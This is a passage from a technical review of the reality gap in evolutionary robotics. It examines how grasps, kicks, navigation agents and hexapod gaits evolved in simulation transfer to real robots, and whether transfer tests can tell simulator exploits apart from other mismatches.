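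Selecting for robustness can also favour the wrong controllers. In the T-shaped maze, the controllers that worked in the most simulated variants usually failed on the real e-puck, and Jakobi's early controllers evolved to exploit the added noise.

Domain randomization is better known for training a single policy, a controller that reacts to what its sensors detect. Aljalbout and colleagues list dexterous manipulation, four-legged walking and champion-level drone racing among its successes. A policy can learn to respond when a surface is more slippery than usual. A stored grasp repeats the same movements whatever happens, so screening can only find grasps that already tolerate the change.

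### Faults that every replay shares

Huber and colleagues identified five main causes of failure on the robots. One was that some grasps were fragile, working only under the exact conditions of the original simulation. Random replays are well suited to finding these grasps, since a few millimeters of displacement usually makes them fail.

Replays with different friction can miss grasps that will fail on the real robot. Real objects often combine several materials, but each simulated object had the same friction all over, including in the replays. The original simulation also used a rolling coefficient of 0.01 and a spinning coefficient of 0.1, the lowest values in the replays' ranges, so no replay had less of either kind of friction than the simulation in which the grasp evolved. A grasp that needs more rolling or spinning friction than the real object provides could therefore pass all 100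 replays.

The other three causes are errors in shape, contact and mass. Some grasps closed on a part of the padlock model that the real padlock doesn't have. In others, the gripper pushed into the object, which the simulated collisions allowed, and lifted it from inside. In a third group, the gripper pressed on one side of an object to flip it up and caught it in the air, which worked only because the simulated mass distribution was wrong.

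Moving the simulated padlock by 5 mm also moves the part that doesn't exist on the real one. Suppose one grasp closes firmly on that part and succeeds in 95 of 100 replays, while another holds the real body near its edge and succeeds in 60. The screen ranks the first grasp higher, even though it can't work on the robot. The mid-air catch might do worse in the replays because it depends on precise timing, but the mass distribution that makes it possible is the same in all of them.

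The mass errors came partly from the object models. Hélénon, Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Plug-and-Play Vision-Based Grasping Module for Robotics*, found that the standard object set had incorrect centers of mass. They replaced each center with the average position of the vertices, the corner points of the object's surface model. This tends to put the center of mass too close to finely detailed areas, which have more vertices. Huber and colleagues suggest randomizing the mass distribution as well, but they consider doing this in a way that resembles real dynamics an open problem.

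The robot trials give some evidence that the replays share a contact error. The scores separated good grasps from bad ones more reliably on the five-finger hand than on the two-finger grippers. The researchers suspect that PyBullet's contact model is too favorable to grasps that squeeze an object from opposite sides, which is how a two-finger gripper works. If so, the error would raise the scores of bad two-finger grasps in every replay.

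Grip force can cause the same problem. In *Speeding up 6-DoF Grasp Sampling with Quality-Diversity* (Huber, Hélénon and colleagues, 2024), the team simulated the gripper without the arm and ranked grasps by a version of the mixture score. They then tried high-ranking grasps on a mug, a bowl, a bleach bottle and a power drill. The success rate was 95 percent with the Franka's two-finger gripper and 72 percent with a four-finger Allegro hand. The Allegro hand succeeded every time with the first three objects but often failed to lift the drill, mainly when it used only two fingers and didn't press hard enough. The replays didn't reveal this problem because they varied the object's position and friction but not the way the hand closed.

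The 72 percent also depends on how often the team tried each object. With equal numbers of trials, perfect results on three of the four objects would have given at least 75 percent, so the drill must have had more than a quarter of the trials. The researchers tried only high-ranking grasps, so it is unclear how much the ranking contributed to the 95 percent.

Some failures come from vision errors rather than from simulated physics. Hélénon and colleagues adapted stored grasps to new object positions by defining each grasp relative to the object's position and orientation, which they estimated with a camera. Their program rejected any grasp that the arm could not reach or that would cause a collision. About 60 percent of some 300 grasps then worked on two robots, and vision errors were a major cause of the failures. For example, the program misjudged the drill's orientation when the drill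 was too far from the camera. Replays that shift an object by a few millimeters don't test whether a grasp can tolerate an error that large.

### Checking a kick in a second simulator

A different simulator can change things that random replays leave fixed, such as the way the program calculates a collision. Eaton (2016), in *Bridging the Reality Gap*, used one to screen kicks for the Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall. The evolutionary algorithm chose the angles of 24 joints at four moments of the kick, together with the timing. If the ball moved forward, the fitness was

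f = 100 · t · (1 + d)

where t is the time the robot stayed upright, up to five seconds, and d is the distance the ball traveled. The kicks evolved in the V-REP simulator, using the Bullet physics engine. Eaton then replayed them in Webots, which uses the ODE engine.

The two programs also had different models of the robot. V-REP's model had problems with the center of mass of some body parts. A kick that kept the robot balanced only because of these errors would probably make it fall over in Webots, unless the Webots model had the same errors.

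To test the screen, Eaton took ten kicks that worked in V-REP and tried all of them on the robot, including those that had failed in Webots:

| Behavior in Webots | Number of kicks | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 5 | 4 stable |
| Fell in one test or wobbled badly | 3 | 2 fell, 1 kicked well but wobbled |
| Unstable in every test | 2 | Both fell |

The kicks that were unstable in Webots were also tried on the robot. Screening them out would have raised the share of stable kicks on the robot from four in ten to four in five, without losing any stable ones. It would have discarded one effective kick, but that kick wobbled so much that it might have damaged the robot.

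Ten kicks is a small sample, however, and they all came from the same evolutionary run, so some may have been nearly identical. If the wobbly kick counts as a success, four of the five accepted kicks succeeded, as did one of the five rejected ones. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The robot also performed the kicks more slowly than in simulation, and Eaton found that slowing them made them more likely to transfer.

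One of the kicks that worked in both simulators still became slightly unstable on the real robot as it steadied itself at the end. Eaton suspects that the friction in both simulators differed from the friction of the real floor. If so, testing in Webots could not have revealed the problem, because Webots had the same error as V-REP.

The timing of the second simulator also matters. Boeing and Bräunl had earlier tested each controller in several physics engines during evolution and combined the results into one fitness score. This reduces the reward for exploiting a single engine, but selection can then favor controllers that exploit all of them. Eaton used Webots only after evolution, so the kicks could not have evolved to exploit its errors. This advantage would shrink if thousands of kicks were run in Webots and only the highest scorer was kept.

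### Agents that learned to slide along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) found an exploit in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors, by comparing simulated results with real ones. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, they trained nine navigation agents in Habitat, then tested them on a small wheeled robot in a laboratory room and in simulation, using a 3D scan of the same room. The real tests took 405 runs and 40.5 hours.

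Nearly all the agents had success rates close to 100 percent in simulation, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely. The correlation between the two was only 0.18. On a score that combines success with the directness of the route, 9 of the 36 possible pairs of agents ranked in the opposite order on the robot.

The researchers traced much of this to how Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated agent ran into a wall, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. The agents learned to use this to cut corners, and the program measured their route as a straight line even where that line went through the wall. The real robot stopped whenever it touched an obstacle.

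Kadian and colleagues then turned off sliding in the simulated test, without retraining the agents. The correlation for success rose from 0.18 to 0.844, and that for the route score from 0.603 to 0.875. The number of reversed pairs fell from 9 to 5. The simulation predicted the real results best without random errors added to the agents' movements. The researchers chose these settings using the same nine agents, so the correlations might be lower for new agents.

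The change made the simulator better at predicting real performance, but there is little sign that training without sliding made better agents. On the real robot, the three agents trained with sliding averaged a route score of 0.61, while the six trained without it averaged 0.55. The two groups also differed in the amount of noise during training, so this doesn't show that sliding helped either.

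Once researchers suspect a particular simulator fault, they can use simulation to look for controllers that depend on it. In a large set of scanned buildings, turning off sliding reduced the route score of one agent trained with sliding from 0.66 to 0.35. The score of a similar agent trained without sliding and with moderate movement noise fell only from 0.68 to 0.59. But the score of another agent trained without sliding and with more noise fell from 0.78 to 0.53, so a large drop is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an exploit.

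Sliding is still Habitat's default. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) reports that researchers commonly turn it off, but that one of the published codebases it examined had it on.

### How researchers check transfer now

Researchers usually advise finishing with tests on the real robot. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend evaluating a policy on the robot after training it in simulation, then using the results to adjust the simulator and train again. *Physical AI* adds that researchers should report errors in sensing, physics and actuation separately, because success under carefully matched conditions doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

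When new robot trials are too costly or dangerous, Aljalbout and colleagues suggest replaying the commands from an earlier real run in simulation and measuring how far the simulated robot departs from the recorded path. Unlike random replays, this method compares the simulator with reality, so it can reveal an error that every simulated variant shares. But it tests the simulator only on movements the robot has already made. Many controllers in a repertoire produce movements unlike those, and these controllers are likely to include some that exploit the simulator.

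Repertoire researchers do not always report how often their controllers transfer. In *QDTraj*, Kappel, Khoramshahi and colleagues (2026) used MAP-Elites to evolve ways for a Franka arm to open and close objects such as microwaves and faucets. They found an average of 704 successful movements per task in simulation. They demonstrated some movements on a real arm, such as closing a door by gripping it above the handle, but gave no success rate.

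Their simulated test also makes the task easier than it is for a real robot. Once the gripper takes hold, the simulator moves the door and the limp arm follows. The movement counts as successful if the gripper holds on for at least 65 percent of the door's required travel. A real arm has to pull the door, so a grip that passes this test may slip on a real robot. The software can replay each movement with the arm pulling the door, which would be an obvious way to screen out such grips, but the researchers describe the replay only as a way to visualize the results.

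Kappel and colleagues report that their simulator occasionally creates false contacts, which fill groups of neighboring cells with spurious solutions. Small random displacements might not expose these, because if a false contact works from many neighboring starting positions, moving the gripper a few millimeters may just turn one spurious solution into another. They suggest changing the time step and contact settings instead, which addresses the fault more directly. They also rely on compliant control, which lets the real arm give way slightly when it meets unexpected resistance, and on having other movements to try if one fails.

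*RESET* (2026) offers a more complete comparison, though for a different kind of robot controller. Researchers improved programs for household-style tasks in simulation, then ran them unchanged on four robots, where they succeeded in 223 of 280 trials. For two of the robots, they also recreated the object layout from each real trial in simulation and ran the same program there. The simulated and real outcomes agreed in 95 percent of trials on one robot and 90 percent on the other.

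The 90 percent agreement on the second robot is the stronger evidence. The first robot succeeded in 91 percent of its real trials, so always predicting success would have been right almost as often as the simulator. The second succeeded in only 76 percent, so the simulator must have predicted many of its failures correctly. Agreement was much worse on a Unitree G1 humanoid, which succeeded in 84 percent of simulated trials but only 33 percent of real ones. Good agreement on one robot is therefore a poor reason to skip real tests on another.

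Real tests are also more useful when researchers explain the failures. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* notes that several recent navigation studies either used no robot or did not analyze the robot's failures. The paper's four-legged robot found the target object in 45.5 percent of 66 trials, compared with 53.9 percent in the original simulated benchmark. An operator had to stop the robot in two trials because it was trying to walk through glass.

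## Do these methods detect simulator exploits or only measure mismatch?

These methods only measure mismatch. A transfer test can show that a gait covered 30 cm when the simulator predicted 60 cm. Whether the gait is an exploit depends on why the prediction was too high, which the test doesn't show. Koos and colleagues state that T-Resilience doesn't identify the damaged part, and Cully and colleagues describe IT&E as recovering without a detailed understanding of what went wrong.

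A robot can walk well without this explanation, but the people who maintain its simulator and repertoire often need it because the right response to a failed gait depends on the cause.

### Four causes of the same reading

Let y(x) be the distance that the robot's sensor reports for gait x. The difference between the simulated distance f_sim(x) and this reading has three parts:

f_sim(x) − y(x) = e(x) + c(x) − n(x)

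Here e(x) is the simulator's error for an intact robot on the expected floor, c(x) is the distance lost to damage or changed surroundings, and n(x) is the sensor's error, positive when it reports too much. A test gives only the total. Even e(x) has two possible causes, since the simulator may overrate both an exploit and an honest gait. Suppose the simulator predicts 60 cm and the sensor reports 30 cm:

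| Cause | What happened | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited physics error | Most of the simulated movement came from feet that rebound too hard | Discard the gait and repair the contact model |
| Ordinary inaccuracy | The real floor is more slippery, which halves the distance of most gaits | Keep the gait and expect shorter steps |
| Damage or changed surroundings | A motor has lost power | Keep the gait for use after the repair |
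| Faulty measurement | The robot covered 60 cm but the sensor reported 30 cm | Measure again with another sensor |

The first two causes differ in degree. One practical test is to repair the suspected fault and simulate the whole repertoire again. If the suspect gait no longer outperforms similar gaits, it was an exploit. If their performance drops about as much, the simulator was inaccurate but the gait wasn't an exploit. A robot trial can't separate the two causes this way because it replaces all the simulated physics at once.

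A simulator can also be badly wrong without any controller exploiting the error. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment in which Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target. A change to the simulator disabled the arm's main motor, and evolution then took five times as long. The networks compensated by turning the elbow slowly away from the target and whipping it back, so that the whole arm swung round by inertia. On a real arm with a working motor, these networks might have produced quite different movements, and therefore a large disparity. But the fault had made the task harder, so no network owed its score to the fault.

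Changes in the robot's surroundings are just as hard to distinguish from simulator errors. Cully and colleagues also tested IT&E on sloping ground, using the same correction as for a missing leg, and it found gaits faster than the standard tripod gait at every angle. If a hexapod walks more slowly than the simulator predicted, the Gaussian process is updated with the same kind of data whether the cause is a slope, a broken leg or a simulated foot that grips too well.

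### When the measurement is wrong

The IT&E hexapod used a depth camera to estimate how far it had walked. Cully and colleagues checked 40 gaits by hand and found that the median reading was only 2.2 percent too low. But when the robot flipped over, the software could register several meters of forward or backward movement. The researchers therefore set every reading below zero or above two meters to zero. Otherwise, a fall could have looked like the fastest gait in the repertoire and ended the search.

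The rule accepts a fallen robot's false reading if the reading is between zero and two meters. It also counts a genuine gait as a complete failure if the gait covers more than two meters in the five-second trial, or 0.40 m/s. The two-meter limit probably made little difference on the undamaged hexapod, where 95 percent of the final gaits were no faster than 0.36 m/s, but a faster robot would need a higher limit. The software also sometimes reported far too short a distance for a working gait. The program then treated the gait as slow and tried another, which the researchers consider a minor problem because such errors were infrequent.

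On the T-Resilience hexapod, measurement errors were large compared with the threshold for calling a gait transferable. Koos and colleagues measured the distance covered by the tripod gait in six conditions, using both the onboard camera and an external motion-capture system. The two measurements differed by 0 to 11 cm, with an average of 5 cm. With a middle leg missing, for example, the robot covered 15 cm but the camera measured 4 cm. The researchers counted a gait as transferable if the predicted disparity between simulation and reality was below 10 cm, so an 11 cm measurement error could make a perfectly simulated gait look untransferable.

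TBR-Evolution used the same mapping algorithm, also for three-second walks, and its rule for replacing stored gaits had a 5 cm threshold. Fitting a model to many tests averages out some of the measurement error, but near the threshold the program may still have sorted gaits partly by how well the camera tracked them.

A search on a physical robot can exploit a sensor in the same way that a search in simulation can exploit the simulator. For comparison with T-Resilience, Koos and colleagues ran a simple local search directly on the robot, scoring gaits only by the camera's estimate of the distance traveled. In several runs, the search found gaits that made the software greatly overestimate that distance.

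T-Resilience mostly avoided gaits with inflated sensor readings, because those readings disagreed with the simulation. Koos and colleagues call this a "credibility check" on the sensor. It fails when the simulator and the sensor err in the same direction, because a positive n(x) then cancels a positive e(x). If the simulator predicts 70 cm, the robot covers 30 cm and the camera reports 65 cm, the measured disparity is only 5 cm and the gait passes. The algorithm's last step has no such check and keeps whichever tested gait went farthest according to the camera.

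### Good gaits that fail the screen

A screen can miss a gait that works very well on the real robot, either because the simulator underestimates its speed or because its real movement doesn't match the simulated one. T-Resilience can't correct either mistake because it never changes the simulation. Koos and colleagues expected this to make the final gaits slightly less efficient in exchange for a faster search, but they acknowledge two cases in which the loss of efficiency could be much larger.

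The loss of a hind leg, for example, changed the robot's balance so much that the algorithm could hardly find an efficient gait in the time available. The gaits that scored highest in simulation tended to transfer worst. The researchers say that if nobody can repair the leg, the robot should update its model of its own body.

The other is damage so extreme that the algorithm finds no satisfactory gait. In that case, they suggest using the method of Bongard, Zykov and Lipson to build a new model of the body, then running T-Resilience with that model to deal with the remaining reality gap. They also suggest using the sensor data from earlier tests to find a model that minimizes the disparity.

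These replies are plans for future work, and the second depends on a method that found no working gait in the researchers' own comparison. A model fitted to 25 short walks could also match them for the wrong reason, as the tuned friction coefficients in the cube-tossing experiment partly compensated for other errors. And if the best gait fails in simulation because the program computes foot contact poorly, a more accurate model of the body won't help much, since the program will still compute contact the same way.

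Whether a mistaken rejection is permanent depends on the method. IT&E may lower the predicted performance of a sound gait because a neighboring gait failed, but the gait stays in the map and a later trial can raise the prediction. A gait that TBR-Evolution replaces is lost unless evolution happens to produce it again.

### Exploits that pass the screen

Most gaits in a screened repertoire have never run on the robot, so screening judges them by their resemblance to gaits that have. In TBR-Evolution, the model that predicts a gait's error compares the timing of leg contacts but not their forces. Suppose the robot has tested a gait that grips the floor firmly and ends 3 cm from its predicted endpoint. A mutant of that gait puts its feet down at almost the same times but gets much of its simulated speed from an unrealistic rebound. The model predicts an error of about 3 cm for the mutant too.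 The same risk applies to other close relatives of a tested gait, even though the model's predictions might seem most reliable for them.

A gait can also pass its own robot test by coincidence, especially if the test compares only one number. T-Resilience compared only forward distance, so its typical final gaits could drift 10 to 20 cm from the intended direction without penalty. In three of the damaged conditions, the tripod gait turned the robot by about 90 degrees, which would also affect this comparison only by changing the forward distance.

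How often a prediction would match by chance depends heavily on what is measured. As a rough calculation, suppose a gait's real movement had nothing to do with the simulated one. If its real forward distance were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80 cm, it would fall within 10 cm of a prediction near the middle of that range a quarter of the time. If its real endpoint were equally likely to be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 60 cm, it would fall within 10 cm of a predicted endpoint well inside the circle only about 3 percent of the time. Also requiring the final heading to be within 20 degrees would reduce this to about 0.3 percent.

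TBR-Evolution compared endpoints, so coincidences of this kind should be less common there than in T-Resilience. But the simulated robot might still leap to a point that the real one reaches by shuffling. This doesn't matter in open space if the real gait reliably reaches that point. It could matter beside an obstacle, or if the robot walks for longer than the three-second test.

Low disparity also doesn't mean a controller does what its designer wanted. Lehman and colleagues describe how Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for their average speed over ten seconds, hoping they would learn to walk. Instead, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to keep moving. Lehman and colleagues group this case with badly chosen fitness functions, separately from software faults. Falling over requires no error in the simulated physics, so a physical copy would probably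 fall much as predicted and pass a transfer test.

### The robot that walked on its elbows

Strange behavior is not good evidence of an exploit either. For example, IT&E's map contains an elbow-walking gait, which filled the cell for gaits in which no foot touches the ground. The program ignored the first few tenths of a second of each simulation, so the robot's starting position did not disqualify the gait.

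Lehman and colleagues list this gait among unexpected but valid solutions, separately from their examples of faulty physics. However, they describe the robot as simulated and report no physical test of the gait, so their classification rests on how plausible the gait looks in simulation.

Results from a different learning algorithm give some support. *Competitiveness of MAP-Elites against Proximal Policy Optimization on locomotion tasks* (2020) reports that simulated hexapods also often flipped over and walked upside down when trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that produces a single controller instead of a repertoire. The paper attributes this to the model's legs, whose lower parts extend above the knee joints. A gait that works because of the shape of the legs doesn't need an error in the simulated physics. But this result also comes from simulation,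 and the robot hits the ground hard when it lands on its back, an impact that simulators often get wrong.

Testing the gait with IT&E might not have settled the question, because flipping over produced false distance measurements. Even if the robot had walked well on its elbows, the program might have recorded a speed of zero and lowered its predictions for similar gaits.

Another case in the collection is harder to classify. Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box, then disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open or close. The algorithm found movements that forced the fingers open by striking the box in just the right way, after which the fingers gripped it firmly. Lehman and colleagues put this in their section on software and hardware faults, but nothing in the description is physically impossible. Whether the trick works on a particular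 arm depends on how strongly its disabled fingers resist, which a simulator may or may not model correctly.

### What a diagnosis would take

People found the clearest exploits in the collection by watching the simulated behavior and examining the program, without needing a physical test. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Almost at once, evolution produced nearly perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers, which raised suspicions about the simulator. The simulator couldn't store very large forces and sometimes recorded them as zero, so a brake that would have wrecked the aircraft appeared to put no stress on it.

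Fixing a suspected simulator fault can confirm that a controller was exploiting it. During development of the video game *NERO*, simulated robots evolved a wiggle that took them up walls. After the developers worked around a bug in the game engine, the robots walked around the walls instead.

A disparity map, which shows how well each part of a repertoire transfers, could help researchers find less obvious faults. One way to use it would be:

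1. Repeat the worst transfer tests on an intact robot, using a second sensor, to rule out damage and measurement errors.
2. Group the high-disparity gaits by their simulated behavior, for example by when their feet leave the ground.
3. Ask someone who knows the simulator to watch a few gaits from each group beside videos of the real robot and suggest a fault.
4. Correct that part of the simulator and simulate the whole repertoire again.
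5. Check whether the suspected group loses its lead while other gaits keep theirs, then test some of both on the robot.

A high predicted disparity is only a starting point for investigation, because it may reflect missing data, as with the inner patches on the maps in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*. The cause is also hard to infer from that paper's disparity model, which has far more inputs than measurements. Many different sets of weights would fit the data equally well, so a large weight for one foot at one moment doesn't reliably indicate a fault there.

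The corrected maps from IT&E can give a clearer clue. In one example from Cully and colleagues, the robot had lost its left middle leg. After the robot trials, some of the remaining high-speed areas in the map were for gaits that used this leg least, so someone could guess which leg was missing. But the same pattern might appear if the leg were intact and its motor were weaker than in the simulation, so the leg would still need checking.

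A robot can also choose its tests to find the cause. In Bongard, Zykov and Lipson's method, the program kept 16 candidate models of the body and simulated 36 possible actions with each. The robot then performed the action for which their predictions differed most, and the program used the result to improve the models. After 15 tests, it used the best model to evolve a gait. According to Koos and colleagues, only half of the runs in the original experiment found the correct body model, and a related simulated study needed 600 to 1,500 tests to find it consistently. T-Resilience needed 25 tests to find a usable gait without diagnosing the cause. Even a successful search identifies only faults that the candidate models can represent. If the models differ in body shape but share the same contact calculation, the search cannot show that this calculation is wrong.

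In later work, Kadian and colleagues came close to the full procedure with agents that slid along walls, as did Huber and colleagues with failed grasps and Kappel and colleagues with false contacts. In each case, people identified the fault by examining behavior, without a learned disparity map. The studies that learned such maps for walking robots used them to choose gaits and did not report using them to find and repair simulator faults.

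Better records from each transfer test would make it easier to distinguish simulator exploits from other mismatches. The T-Resilience hexapod could detect when its feet touched the ground by measuring motor torque. Comparing these contacts with the simulated ones would show when the two runs first diverged, and at which foot. The algorithm reduced each test to the difference between the simulated and real distances travelled. It also ignored falls, which might have given the clearest evidence of the simulation's errors.
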